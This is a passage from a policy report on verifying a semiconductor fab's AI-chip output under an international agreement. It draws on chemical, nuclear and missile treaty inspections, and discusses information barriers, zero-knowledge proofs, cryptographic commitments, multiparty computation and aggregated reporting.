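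Staff also log off computers, switch off displays and remove sensitive papers. Production records are harder to protect, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered them arguably the greatest risk. It suggested keeping separate records for controlled chemicals, so that a plant could show inspectors only those. But inspectors might insist on seeing all the records to check that the plant had separated them honestly.

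Random selection lets a host keep most rooms closed. Under the Verification Annex, the host can ask inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a building. Suppose a fab's cleanroom has 40 bays (the sections that hold machines), and inspectors may look into ten, picked at random, on each monthly visit. A bay with undeclared activity has a 25 percent chance of being selected each month and a 97 percent chance of being selected at least once in a year (1 − 0.75¹² ≈ 0.97). This assumes that the activity stays in one bay, that inspectors would recognise it, and that the fab cannot clear the bay after it is chosen.

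The host can also limit what inspectors' instruments reveal. A chemical residue can show what else a plant makes, so the host may restrict sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. The United States and the IAEA agreed on a comparable limit for nuclear instruments and environmental samples. In exceptional cases, both the chemical and nuclear rules also allow the host to admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area.

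Some information can stay at the plant. In the second US trial inspection before the chemical treaty took effect, the host company installed a locked container for documents and drawings that inspectors would need on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures. In current US practice, plant representatives help check the draft findings before the two team leaders sign them.

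### Missiles at the gate and warheads under covers

Two arms control treaties tested simpler ways to count weapons without revealing secrets about them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based American and Soviet missiles. A plant at Votkinsk in Russia had made one of them, the SS-20, and still made the SS-25, a legal missile that looked much like it. The Americans needed to know that no SS-20s were leaving the plant.

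The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how US inspectors monitored the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk without going inside. From July 1988, the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors there to watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter. They could weigh, measure and scan any rail car big enough to hold a banned missile. Length helped them tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, because the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year to check that an SS-25 canister did not contain an SS-20.

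In return, Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Hercules Corporation owned the plant, so a private manufacturer has already had a rival power's inspectors at its gates. The inspectors measured cargo above an agreed size, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The arrangement depended on both sides accepting the equipment. In March 1990 they disagreed about whether CargoScan, the large American X-ray machine at Votkinsk, was ready for use, and a missile left the plant during the dispute. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode "a rare low point" in carrying out the treaty. The treaty ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *INF Treaty*).

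Gate monitoring would be harder at a fab than at a missile factory because dies are much smaller than missiles. A die of 8 square centimetres weighs about 1.4 grams at the usual wafer thickness, so 10,000 of them weigh about 14 kilograms. Fabs normally ship whole wafers, which are too wide for a pocket, but a dishonest fab could cut them into dies on site. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for monitoring exits exempt departing staff and their private cars from inspection. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would need to search people as well, or the parties would have to accept that small numbers of chips could get out.

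New START, a US–Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, brought inspectors much closer to the secret. They had to count the warheads on a missile without learning the shape of its re-entry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. At the start of a visit, the host declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the host put a soft cover over each of its re-entry vehicles before showing them the inside. Inspectors counted the covered shapes and checked the total against the declaration.

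The cover must still let inspectors count what is underneath. Under START, an earlier treaty, the United States complained that some Russian covers made this hard. A good cover also cannot keep inspections going when relations break down. Baker notes that both countries suspended New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026.

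A wafer box already works much like a soft cover, because the wafers lie flat in slots and an inspector looking into the open front can count their edges without seeing the patterns on top. But the edges don't show which product the wafers carry, so an inspector looking for AI chips would have to see the surface of at least some of them.

### A visit to a fab, step by step

Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection of fabs as highly feasible and expect it to take less than a year to prepare. A foundry would first want to know exactly what inspectors would see. No inspectorate has made a visit like the one described here, which combines the chemical, nuclear and missile precedents with the earlier fab example.

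Suppose the fab finishes 40,000 wafers a month. Of these, 10,000 carry a controlled AI processor, with 64 dies per wafer and a yield of 45 percent. The other 30,000 carry phone chips and other uncontrolled products. If each wafer takes three months to make, the fab has about 120,000 unfinished wafers at any time, in 4,800 boxes of 25.

Before inspections begin, the fab and the verifier negotiate a standing agreement that names four places inspectors may always enter: the store for blank wafers, the wafer test area, the scrap store and the loading dock. The IAEA uses the term "strategic points" for places that together provide the information necessary and sufficient for its checks. Each month the fab declares, for each product code, how many wafers it held at the start and end of the month, and how many it started, finished and scrapped during the month. It also declares which codes are controlled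 and how many good dies it found on the finished wafers.

The verifier gives 24 hours' notice, the usual minimum under the Additional Protocol, and cameras film the exits throughout. When the notice arrives, the fab's transport system generates a list of every box's position and product code. The fab must hand over this list before it learns which boxes the inspectors will choose.

Inspectors leave their phones, cameras and magnifiers outside. Staff remove papers and customers' names from the route, cover the labels on gas cabinets and switch off machine screens. Machines in a highly automated fab usually receive their instructions from a central computer, so turning off the screens should not stop production, although engineers would need to turn a screen back on quickly if its machine failed. Inspectors can look into ten bays of their choice from the doorways, and the other bays stay closed.

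Inspectors choose 60 boxes of wafers, most from the list to find any that are missing and some directly from the storage racks to find any that nobody listed. The fab loads each box into a sorting machine, which counts the wafers, reads their serial numbers and lifts one out behind a window. The inspectors can see with the naked eye whether that wafer has about 60 large dies or several hundred small ones, but not the wiring. At five minutes a box, this takes five hours.

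If 5 percent of the boxes held AI wafers under a false product code, a sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The mislabeled boxes would contain 6,000 unfinished wafers, enough to produce about 57,600 undeclared good dies a month. If only 0.5 percent of the boxes were mislabeled, the fab could divert about 5,760 dies a month, and a single visit would have a 26 percent chance of detecting the diversion. Twelve monthly visits would raise that chance to 97 percent, but by then the fab might have diverted nearly 70,000 dies.

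The naked-eye check does not work for every wafer. A large server or network chip can look like an AI processor, so inspectors would follow boxes of such wafers to the packaging plant and see whether the dies get high-bandwidth memory. A wafer also has no visible grid before its first layer is printed.

Inspectors watch the fab crush its scrapped wafers. Rejected dies are harder to account for because they usually leave the fab on the same wafers as the good ones. Inspectors therefore pick a few finished wafers and watch the fab retest dies it has recorded as dead. They see only whether each die passes or fails. A second team at the packager counts the good dies and watches workers destroy the rejects. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly treats broken and defective chips as working until the verifier has certified their destruction.

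Finished wafers go to the packager in boxes with numbered seals. The inspectors take away a signed statement that says whether the books balance, how many boxes did not match the list, and which questions remain open. Their notes, the box list and the site map stay at the fab in a cabinet with two locks, one for the fab and one for the inspectors. The fab can correct errors in the draft statement and ask inspectors to leave out a secret, but it cannot remove an open question.

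The table sets out how the visit meets the duty to answer for what the fab hides.

| What the fab hides | What inspectors still need to know | How the fab answers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine settings | Whether machines are making undeclared AI wafers | Opens boxes that inspectors choose at random |
| Interior of most bays | Whether they hold unlisted boxes | Opens the doors of ten bays chosen by inspectors |
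| Customers' names | Which products are controlled | Gives product codes and shows the wafers |
| Test program | Whether rejected dies are really dead | Retests some in front of inspectors; the packager destroys the rest |
| Detailed records of uncontrolled products | Whether AI wafers are booked under other codes | Gives wafer totals by code and opens some of the boxes |

Inspectors would still learn the yield of the AI processor and the volume of each coded product, but they would not normally see any part of a recipe.

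### When the covered bay is the one under suspicion

Suppose inspectors think that bay 12 holds undeclared AI wafers, but the fab has closed it to protect a new process. The fab then has to offer another way to check. It could let inspectors stand at the bay's entrances for a day, count the boxes going in and out, and open some of them. American inspectors did this for a whole missile plant at Votkinsk. If doubts remained, the fab could cover the machines and let inspectors look in from the doorway, or admit one inspector to check for stored boxes. None of these steps requires anyone to read a machine's settings.

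Delay can defeat this approach. In a chemical challenge inspection, the host can wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before giving it access to the site. Plants already declared under the treaty get at most three hours for the briefing and plan once inspectors reach the perimeter. An automated fab might empty a bay in less than a day. The box list made at the time of notice would help inspectors trace boxes that had been moved, but only if the fab had listed them.

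Inspectors also cannot force the fab to remove a cover, because the Verification Annex leaves that decision to the host. A host can falsely claim to have made every reasonable effort, so an honest fab with a valuable secret may look exactly like a cheating one. Inspectors need to take unanswered questions seriously for the inspection to be worth anything, but without treating every cover as evidence of guilt, which would defeat the right to cover things.

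An agreement could specify in advance what happens when a fab leaves an inspector's question unanswered. The American due-diligence rule presumes that an advanced chip is controlled until someone shows otherwise, and a verifier could likewise presume that a closed bay is full of wafers. If bay 12 has room for 100 boxes, the verifier would add 2,500 wafers, or 160,000 dies, to the fab's declared output until the fab gives a satisfactory answer. A fab with a real secret could keep it by accepting the higher count. This would work only if the agreement capped output, and it would not reassure a government that believed the bay held a stockpile for use after the agreement collapsed.

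### When the layout is the secret

Covering machines does little to hide how many of each type a foundry has or how it has arranged them. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that merely seeing a chemical plant might reveal a valuable process configuration. A trained engineer who could list a fab's machines might infer something about its materials and how it prints the finest layers.

The best way to protect a foundry's secrets is to keep inspectors out of the bays. Inspectors can count the wafers coming in, going out and being scrapped from the four strategic points, and fab staff can bring boxes from the bays to the sorting machine. For a foundry with an especially sensitive layout, the agreement could drop the doorway checks and rely on the box count and checks at the exits, as the INF treaty did.

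Without the doorway checks, however, inspectors could miss a hidden store of wafers or a small production line with its own supplies until its output reached an exit. Comparing the fab with its declared layout, as Baker suggests, would find such a line, but the foundry would have to disclose the layout. It could show the layout to one inspector it had approved, who would report only whether the building matched. The foundry would then depend on that inspector's discretion.

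Gate counts are also not enough if the agreement regulates what chips contain. Some proposals would require on-chip controls, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might need to evaluate designs and test randomly selected chips to confirm that the controls work. Such tests would expose part of a customer's design, but not the layout of the fab.

### When the inspector is a process engineer

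An expert can learn a lot from a brief look. The third US trial inspection tested this at a Monsanto chemical plant in Luling, Louisiana. The team included a Monsanto engineer, unfamiliar with the plant, whose task was to learn as much proprietary information as he could. By looking around and auditing plant records, he deduced enough about the production process to save a competitor significant development time and money.

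The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case. The engineer had two and a half days to spy, no inspection duties and looser supervision than his colleagues. He also had access to plant records, which a fab can restrict. The office thought a rival would find it easier and cheaper to hire, bribe or blackmail an employee than to place a spy on the right inspection team.

A fab could reduce the risk further by matching inspectors to tasks. Auditors can count boxes, check seals and reconcile the records without knowing how to design an etching process. A process engineer would come only when a technical dispute required one, and would see only the equipment in dispute.

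But a team without process engineers is easier to fool. An auditor might accept a false explanation for an unusual scrap rate or fail to notice that a machine was not doing what the fab had declared. The people best able to detect cheating often also have the skills to steal secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment saw the same dilemma in chemical inspections.

Frequent visits make the problem worse. The Office of Technology Assessment expected at most two routine inspections a year at a commercial chemical plant, while the fab in this example has twelve. An engineer who returned every month could notice a new gas cabinet in March and a different machine in June, and work out what had changed. Rotating inspectors would limit what any one person could piece together, but if they all reported to the same government, it could combine their observations.

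Managed access therefore weakens premise 3 of the foundries' objection, that what inspectors see will leak, because inspectors have less to leak. It protects recipes best, since inspectors can do most of their counting far from the machines.

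## Information barriers and cryptographic proofs

Even under managed access, inspectors who count both a fab's wafers and its good dies learn its yield. An information barrier could keep that figure from them. It is any device or procedure that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer, usually pass or fail. Cryptographic proofs could similarly let a fab show that its records add up without disclosing them. Nobody appears to have used either method to inspect a fab, so the applications to fabs below are inferences from nuclear trials, standard cryptography and a few small industrial projects.

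### A sealed instrument with two lights

Information barriers come from attempts to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads. If a country declares that a closed container holds plutonium from a warhead, an inspector could check with a gamma-ray detector. But a full reading would show the exact mix of plutonium isotopes, which the country may keep secret. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that unrestricted access to a warhead would also breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Engineers therefore enclose the detector and a small computer in a shielded box. The computer compares the reading with agreed limits and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

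The host needs to know that the box does not store or transmit the reading, and the inspector needs to know that the green light depends on what the container holds. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, calls the host's examination of the box "certification" and the inspector's "authentication", and notes that both are easier if the box is simple and has an open design. But a step that reassures one side can alarm the other. An inspector would like to take the box away after a measurement to look for tampering, but the host fears that it may still contain secrets.

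### What the nuclear trials found

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. They first looked for an instrument that could take unrestricted measurements without collecting secret information. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, reports in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they found none and chose information barriers instead. The device would test three attributes: whether plutonium was present, whether it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. A pass did not prove that the container held a warhead. The participants had decided against identifying warheads, partly because inspectors would have needed a known genuine warhead for comparison.

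American engineers showed a prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999, but nobody had certified or authenticated it, according to White. In August 2000 they demonstrated a more ambitious system to a Russian delegation. It tested six attributes in about an hour, on samples that included a component of an American nuclear weapon. If anyone breached the enclosure, a watchdog circuit cut the power, erasing the readings from memory. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the Russians chose one sample for a repeat measurement and could approach the equipment only after the hosts had shut it down and secured it. The United States had certified the system for its own facility and documented it as if Russian experts would authenticate it.

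Russia later built a related device, which it certified and demonstrated at Sarov in 2009, long after the Trilateral Initiative had ended. The initiative's working group had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from verifying the material, but political support faded in Washington and Moscow, and the project closed before either government signed an agreement to use the method.

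Another American system, built between 2005 and 2008, used ordinary commercial parts, on the argument that neither side was likely to have tampered with products sold worldwide. It ran Windows XP, with a script that imitated a keyboard and mouse. White concludes that commercial equipment made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate. General-purpose products have many functions that a barrier does not need, and their makers rarely publish the full design.

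Britain and Norway tried designing an information barrier together from the start. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports a first field test of two prototypes in June 2009. A later version measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. Engineers then improved its analysis and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. It could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but both countries still describe it as a research tool that would be hard to deploy.

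In a 2010 exercise, the Norwegian inspectors knew so little about the building and the container that they could not rule out a host "spoofing" the measurement, and they never settled on a way to inspect. A fab that covers most of its bays could create the same doubt about a sealed device in one of them. Managed access can therefore make an information barrier harder to trust, because inspectors who cannot see inside the device need to see its surroundings.

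### A test that never records the secret

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argued that information barriers make inspection systems too complex and hard to certify. They wanted a test in which no device ever held the secret, so they borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace the idea to work by the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s.

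*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes a test that compares a warhead inspectors accept as genuine with another that the host says is identical. Neutrons sent through a warhead onto a grid of detectors would record a shadow picture, which is secret. So the host secretly loads two grids in advance with the negative of that picture. If 1,000 neutrons would reach a detector, the host loads it with 4,000 counts, so that every detector should finish at 5,000. The inspector then randomly chooses which grid goes behind which warhead. If the warheads match, every detector on both grids finishes at 5,000, apart from random noise, and the inspector learns nothing about the design.

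A host with a fake could load one grid with a negative that matches the fake, but would not know where the inspector would put that grid. Each round therefore has a 50 percent chance of exposing the fake. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95 percent after five rounds (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). When the test fails, the grid shows part of the difference between the two objects, so a host who cheats may reveal the secret, as may an honest host who loads a grid wrongly.

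The 2014 results came from calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built a version without electronic detectors, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), and used it to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. That was a laboratory demonstration, and according to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, decades of research have not fully produced an optimal protocol.

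Engineers are also working on simpler barriers and are still looking for a device that both sides would trust, 27 years after the Los Alamos prototype. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept device that counts neutrons only in a few chosen energy ranges. The device is built from a small number of large, separate parts to make it easier to certify and authenticate.

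### Two sealed devices for a fab

Counting wafers is easier than measuring plutonium. A counter at the end of the production line could shine a beam across the edges of the wafers in each passing box, read the product code on the box and keep a running total for each code. At the end of each month, the fab would enter its own confidential totals, and the device would show a green light if they matched its count. The inspector would learn that the fab's wafer records were right without learning how many wafers it had made. Even if the fab then published its total of 288,000 good dies, the inspector could not calculate the yield without the number of wafers.

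The device would need some tolerance, or one misread wafer would turn the light red. A tolerance of 20 AI wafers a month would let a fab hide 20 × 64 × 0.45 = 576 good dies. The parties would also have to limit how often anyone could query the device. One fixed question a month would reveal far less than letting an inspector enter guesses and see whether the true total was higher or lower. By halving the range each time, the inspector could find any number up to a million in 20 guesses.

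The counter relies on the code on the box, so an imaging device would have to check what the box contains. It would photograph a wafer, compare the dies with the design registered under that code and show only "match" or "no match". Fabs already own optical machines that compare dies with each other or with the design file to find defects. But these machines are complicated and their software belongs to the toolmaker, so inspectors would face the problem White describes with commercial parts.

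A lower-resolution camera might be enough. With pixels 10 micrometres wide, a picture of an 800-square-millimetre die has 8 million pixels. That should show the chip's main blocks but not its finest wires, which are hundreds of times narrower than a pixel. If the camera leaked its pictures, they would reveal a rough floor plan of the customer's chip, but not a design that anyone could copy.

The comparison is reliable only if the registered design is what the fab says it is. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) makes the same point about every warhead test that relies on a reference object. If a fab registered an AI processor as a network chip, the device would show a match every time. Someone both sides trust would have to examine each new design once, before production.

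The Trilateral Initiative avoided this difficulty by testing attributes, and a fab inspection could do the same. A device might measure the area of each die and show a red light if the area exceeds an agreed limit, which requires no reference design. The device would also flag large server and network chips, which would need a separate check.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a stricter scheme for a fab making security processors for an international agreement. The fab's machines might be locked to one approved design, and the overseeing body would have to authorize any other. Overseers would watch through cameras, and researchers would attack randomly chosen samples. Some chips would be fully imaged to check for hidden changes to the circuits. These measures suit a plant with one product, but a foundry with thousands would probably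 refuse to seek authorization for each design change.

Full imaging usually destroys the chip, which creates disputes. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum post, points out that a half-dismantled chip may no longer be able to identify itself electronically, so a dishonest examiner could make a false accusation. It suggests mixing some deliberately altered chips into the batch and keeping a sealed record of which ones they are. Inspectors could test a fab's imaging device in the same way, by occasionally inserting an unregistered die and checking that the light turns red.

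### Committing to a log

A fab could put its records behind an information barrier without special hardware by using a cryptographic commitment. This is like handing the verifier a sealed envelope, because the fab fixes what its records contain before it knows which ones the verifier will ask to see.

1. At an agreed moment, the fab writes an entry for every wafer on the site, giving its serial number, product code, box and location.
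2. It adds a long random number to each entry. Without one, a rival could try every likely entry until something matched.
3. It runs each entry through a hash function, a standard calculation that produces a fingerprint of fixed length. Any change to the entry changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same one.
4. It gives the fingerprints to the verifier and keeps the entries.
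5. The two sides draw entries at random, using a method that neither controls.
6. The fab reveals those entries with their random numbers. The verifier recalculates the fingerprints, then looks at the wafers.

The fab can hash the wafer fingerprints in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until only one fingerprint remains. This takes 17 rounds for 120,000 unfinished wafers. The verifier keeps only the final fingerprint, so the fab does not have to hand over one for every wafer. When the fab opens a log entry, it also supplies 17 other fingerprints to show that the entry was part of the original log.

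Suppose 1 percent of the entries are false because the fab has recorded AI wafers as phone chips. As with the earlier sample of finished wafers, 300 random openings have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false entry. In general:

openings for a 95% chance ≈ 3 / share of entries that are false

The size of the log hardly affects the amount of checking needed unless very few entries are false. The table shows how quickly the checking increases as the amount of cheating falls, for 120,000 wafers with 64 dies each and a yield of 45 percent.

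| False entries | Good AI dies they would hide | Openings for a 95% chance of drawing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (1%) | 34,560 | about 300 |
| 120 (0.1%) | 3,456 | about 3,000 |
| 12 (0.01%) | 346 | about 26,500 |
| 1 | 29 | 114,000 |

Participants in the Trilateral Initiative also used a figure of about 1 percent, without formally adopting it, to decide how many containers to sample. They assumed that a country withdrawing that share of the monitored material could signal a strategic change. Whether the same share is tolerable for AI chips depends on the treaty. If each die matches an H100, the 34,560 dies in the first row are more than 2,000 times the 16-chip threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

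Inspectors also need time to find the wafers. At five minutes a box, finding 300 wafers in 300 boxes takes 25 hours. Opening 25 entries a month takes about two hours each month and gives the same 95 percent chance of catching the fab over a year, if it keeps cheating at the same rate. By the end of that year, the fab could have finished about 138,000 undeclared good dies.

Opening even a random sample of entries reveals something about the fab's product mix. If a quarter of the wafers carry AI processors, a sample of 300 will usually show that share to within five percentage points. A log of finished wafers that also listed the number of good dies on each would reveal more, because the sample would include about 75 AI wafers, enough to estimate their yield to within a few percentage points. The fab should therefore commit to each item in an entry separately, so that it can open only the serial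 number, product code and location.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes the same sequence for data centres. Taps on every wire that carries information in or out would hash whatever passes. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash, and a privacy-preserving facility would examine it. A fab has no comparable point that every wafer must pass through, although its doors come close.

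### Proving totals without showing entries

Some commitments also allow arithmetic on hidden numbers. To commit to a number m, the fab picks a random number r and publishes

commitment = gᵐ × hʳ

where g and h are public values and the arithmetic wraps round at a very large number, as hours do on a clock. Nobody can work backwards from the result to m. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them, because gᵃ × gᵇ = gᵃ⁺ᵇ.

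Suppose the fab publishes commitments to its finished AI wafers, good dies and rejects. Each wafer has 64 dies, so the verifier raises the wafer commitment to the 64th power and divides it by the other two. If the books balance, the powers of g cancel:

64 × 10,000 − 288,000 − 352,000 = 0

Only a power of h is left. The fab reveals the exponent and the verifier checks it, while the three totals stay secret. The fab must also give a range proof, which shows that none of the totals is negative. Otherwise it could use one false figure to cancel another. A range proof can also show that the number of good dies is within a cap of 400,000 without revealing that it is 288,000.

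Premise 1 of the foundries' objection, that a verifier cannot confirm output without seeing secrets, is therefore too strong even for yield, because the verifier can use the yield in the calculation without learning it. Inspectors still have to test or destroy the rejects, and if they counted the rejects and also knew the number of wafers, they would learn the yield. A sealed counter could count the rejects instead.

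Proofs of this kind are now common in software. The cryptocurrency Monero, for example, uses commitments and range proofs to hide payment amounts. Methods for proving things about physical processes are much less developed. In *Verifiable Manufacturing Using Blockchain*, Chiu, Panda and colleagues (2021) connected a milling machine and a barcode scanner to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, which stood in for a factory controller. The controller recorded each stage of a job, such as reading the right file and scanning the part. Software based on zero-knowledge proofs then checked that the stages matched an approved sequence, and a shared ledger stored the result.

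The system caught one failed run and confirmed one successful run. To save computing time, it reused a single proof for all items made to the same specification. Chiu and colleagues worked out the valid sequences by hand, which was possible only because the job was so simple. A foundry's process recipe has at least hundreds of steps. Their controller also sends the full sequence to the network for checking, because the aim was to show customers that a supplier had followed an agreed specification. A foundry that wanted to hide its recipe from the other members of the network would need a different design.

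### Computing across several firms

Some of the best checks on a fab compare its figures with those of other companies. The number of dies the packager received should match the number the foundry shipped, and the memory makers' deliveries should match the number of finished processors. None of these companies wants to show its books to the others. Multi-party computation lets them check whether their figures match while each keeps its own private.

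Secure multiparty computation starts by splitting each number into parts. To hide 288,000, the foundry sends the random number 731,405 to one server and 556,595 to another. These add up to 1,288,000, which becomes 288,000 when the counting wraps round at a million. Neither server can learn anything from its own part. The packager splits its figure in the same way, and each server subtracts the packager's part from the foundry's. When the servers add their results together, they get zero if the two companies' figures agree. Longer calculations need more elaborate steps but use the same principle.

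*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Semiconductor Testing* (Hasler, 2022) describes a University of Stuttgart project that applied this method to real chip-test data from Advantest, a maker of test equipment. Chip designers, test houses and toolmakers all have data they would rather not share, including yields. The Stuttgart system ran on two rented cloud servers. It keeps the inputs private as long as at least one server is honest, and if the other server tries to alter the calculation, the honest one will detect this and stop.

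One trial counted how many measurements of each wafer or die fell outside their limits. Each sample took 389 milliseconds of preparation, which the servers can do before any data arrive, and 10 milliseconds of calculation afterward. At that speed, the fab's 640,000 AI dies would need about 69 hours of preparation and less than two hours of calculation a month. An AI processor may need more measurements than the chips in the trial, but the work can run on many machines in parallel. The project ran 83 computations at once without slowing any of them down.

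Network traffic accounted for about 98 percent of the computing cost. The preparation required exchanging 20.3 megabytes per sample, or about 13 terabytes for the 640,000 dies. Hasler was working on ways to cut that traffic by a factor of 8 to 32. Cost and speed are probably minor obstacles for a monthly treaty check.

Finding two servers that will not collude may be harder when the parties are rival states. Each state could run one of the servers to protect its own companies' data. The companies would also have to agree on which outputs the system may release, because it hides the inputs but not what someone can deduce from the output.

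Confidential computing, in which a processor isolates a calculation from the machine's owner, is an alternative that needs less computation. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that both sides can inspect such code and design it to forget what it has seen, neither of which is possible with a human inspector. But he doubts that today's versions would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For the most sensitive secrets, he suggests combining commitments with a secure data centre that both sides oversee. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, also prefers to examine evidence in isolated facilities and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when they mature. Both discuss AI computations, which are far larger than a fab's monthly accounts, so their caution about performance applies less to wafer totals.

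### The wafer that nobody logged

A proof can show that a log is consistent, but not that it matches what the factory made. Suppose a fab makes 400 AI wafers a month and leaves them out of its records. Every entry that the verifier opens will be true, the totals will balance, and if the packager never sees the wafers, a joint computation will find no mismatch. Neither industrial project solves this problem, because Chiu and colleagues trust the machine and its controller, and Hasler assumes that nobody has compromised the test equipment.

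Inspectors have to check the log for both false and missing entries. To find false entries, they pick entries from the log and look for the wafers. To find missing ones, they pick wafers from the floor and ask the fab to open the matching entries. If 1 percent of the wafers on the floor have no entry, 300 random picks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But a fab would not leave unlogged wafers where inspectors can pick them, so the real chance depends on how much of the building inspectors can enter.

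A fab could also engrave the same serial number on two wafers and log only one. Whichever wafer the inspector picked, its number would match a genuine entry. Each entry therefore needs to record the wafer's location at a fixed moment, because one wafer cannot be in two boxes at once.

A sealed counter at the store for blank wafers would help detect wafers hidden elsewhere in the building. Every product starts as a blank, so an unlogged wafer would make the counter's total larger than the log's. The counter could publish a cryptographic commitment to its total, and the fab could prove that the log's total matches without revealing the number. Fabs also use blanks as test wafers, which they often polish and reuse, so the log would have to include those too. The counter would still not record blanks brought in through an unmonitored door.

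Inspectors might discover some unlogged wafers only after the chips had left the fab. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, describes an industry-standard identifier that manufacturers burn into each die. It typically records the production lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. Cankaya infers that TSMC almost certainly keeps a matching record of every AI chip it has made, though TSMC has not confirmed this. An inspector who read a chip's identifier in a data centre could ask the fab to open the entry for its wafer. If there was no entry, the fab would have to explain why. A cheating fab could burn in false identifiers, but it would have to copy them from logged chips, and inspectors might then find two chips sharing an identifier.

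No single tool here is enough. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* about a different problem: how a buyer or a government can know that nobody has tampered with a chip. They trace possible attacks from design through manufacturing and find that no existing countermeasure protects against all of them. They therefore propose several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips where a successful attack would do most harm. They also propose neutral verification authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing to help overcome the industry's secrecy, and they hope that rival states could use such a system together.

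Their proposal addresses the integrity of chips rather than the number a fab has made, so it does not show that counting output would work. But both tasks need records that link a physical chip to its wafer and design. Tiers would also suit a count, since a fab could commit to entries for all its wafers while inspectors focused mostly on AI processors and similar products.

### How ready the tools are

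The maturity ratings in the table are judgements as of December 2026. Most of the gaps in the last column concern trust and access, so better mathematics would close few of them.

| Tool | What exists | What a fab inspection still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed wafer counter | Routine sensors for counting wafers; barriers in nuclear demonstrations | A device that both sides have certified and authenticated |
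| Sealed imaging device | Routine optical inspection machines, but apparently no barrier for chips | A much simpler machine and trustworthy reference designs |
| Commitments with random openings | Standard cryptography | An agreed form of log and access to the wafers |
| Proofs that totals balance | Working software in other fields | Adaptation to fab records and a check on rejects |
| Proofs that a machine followed its steps | One small demonstration on a milling machine | Trusted controllers and a way to handle long recipes |
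| Computation across firms | A prototype tested on real chip data | Servers that will not collude and honest inputs |

Commitments could come into use first, because a fab can make them without letting anyone in. The chip industry already has its own reasons to be interested in related records. *Silicon Provenance*, from the trade association SEMI, describes digital signatures and hashes that would tie design files and manufacturing data to the finished chip, mainly to prevent counterfeiting and tampering. A foundry could start depositing monthly fingerprints of its wafer logs before any treaty existed. If a treaty followed years later, inspectors could open entries from that period and compare them with chips already in use, and the foundry would have disclosed nothing in the meantime.

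## Aggregated reporting

Under a treaty that caps AI chips, governments will want to know how many chips the other side has made. Fingerprints of a fab's records don't reveal this, even if the fab deposits them for years. Aggregated reporting gives governments totals or ranges instead of figures for each firm, customer or product.

A report can add up figures in several ways:

- across firms, giving the number of AI dies that all foundries made in a month;
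- across customers, giving the number that one foundry made for all its designers together;
- across time, giving a year's output instead of each month's.

It can also replace an exact figure with a range. Each method hides different information. The fab in the earlier example makes 288,000 good AI dies a month, or about 3.5 million a year. A rival could not tell from the yearly figure whether output was rising from month to month, which matters most while a new process is starting up.

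The protection also depends on who adds up the figures. If the verifier receives every fab's figures and passes on only the sum, the individual figures are hidden from other governments and the public but not from the inspectors. If the foundries report only the sum, the inspectors learn little, but they also have no individual figures to check.

### When a total gives away its parts

Statistical agencies have the same problem when they publish business survey results. According to the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), British law forbids tables that would disclose information about an individual business without its written consent. Agencies also may not reveal exactly how many firms contributed to a figure if fewer than five did.

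sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to protecting such tables, sets out three common tests of whether a total is safe to publish:

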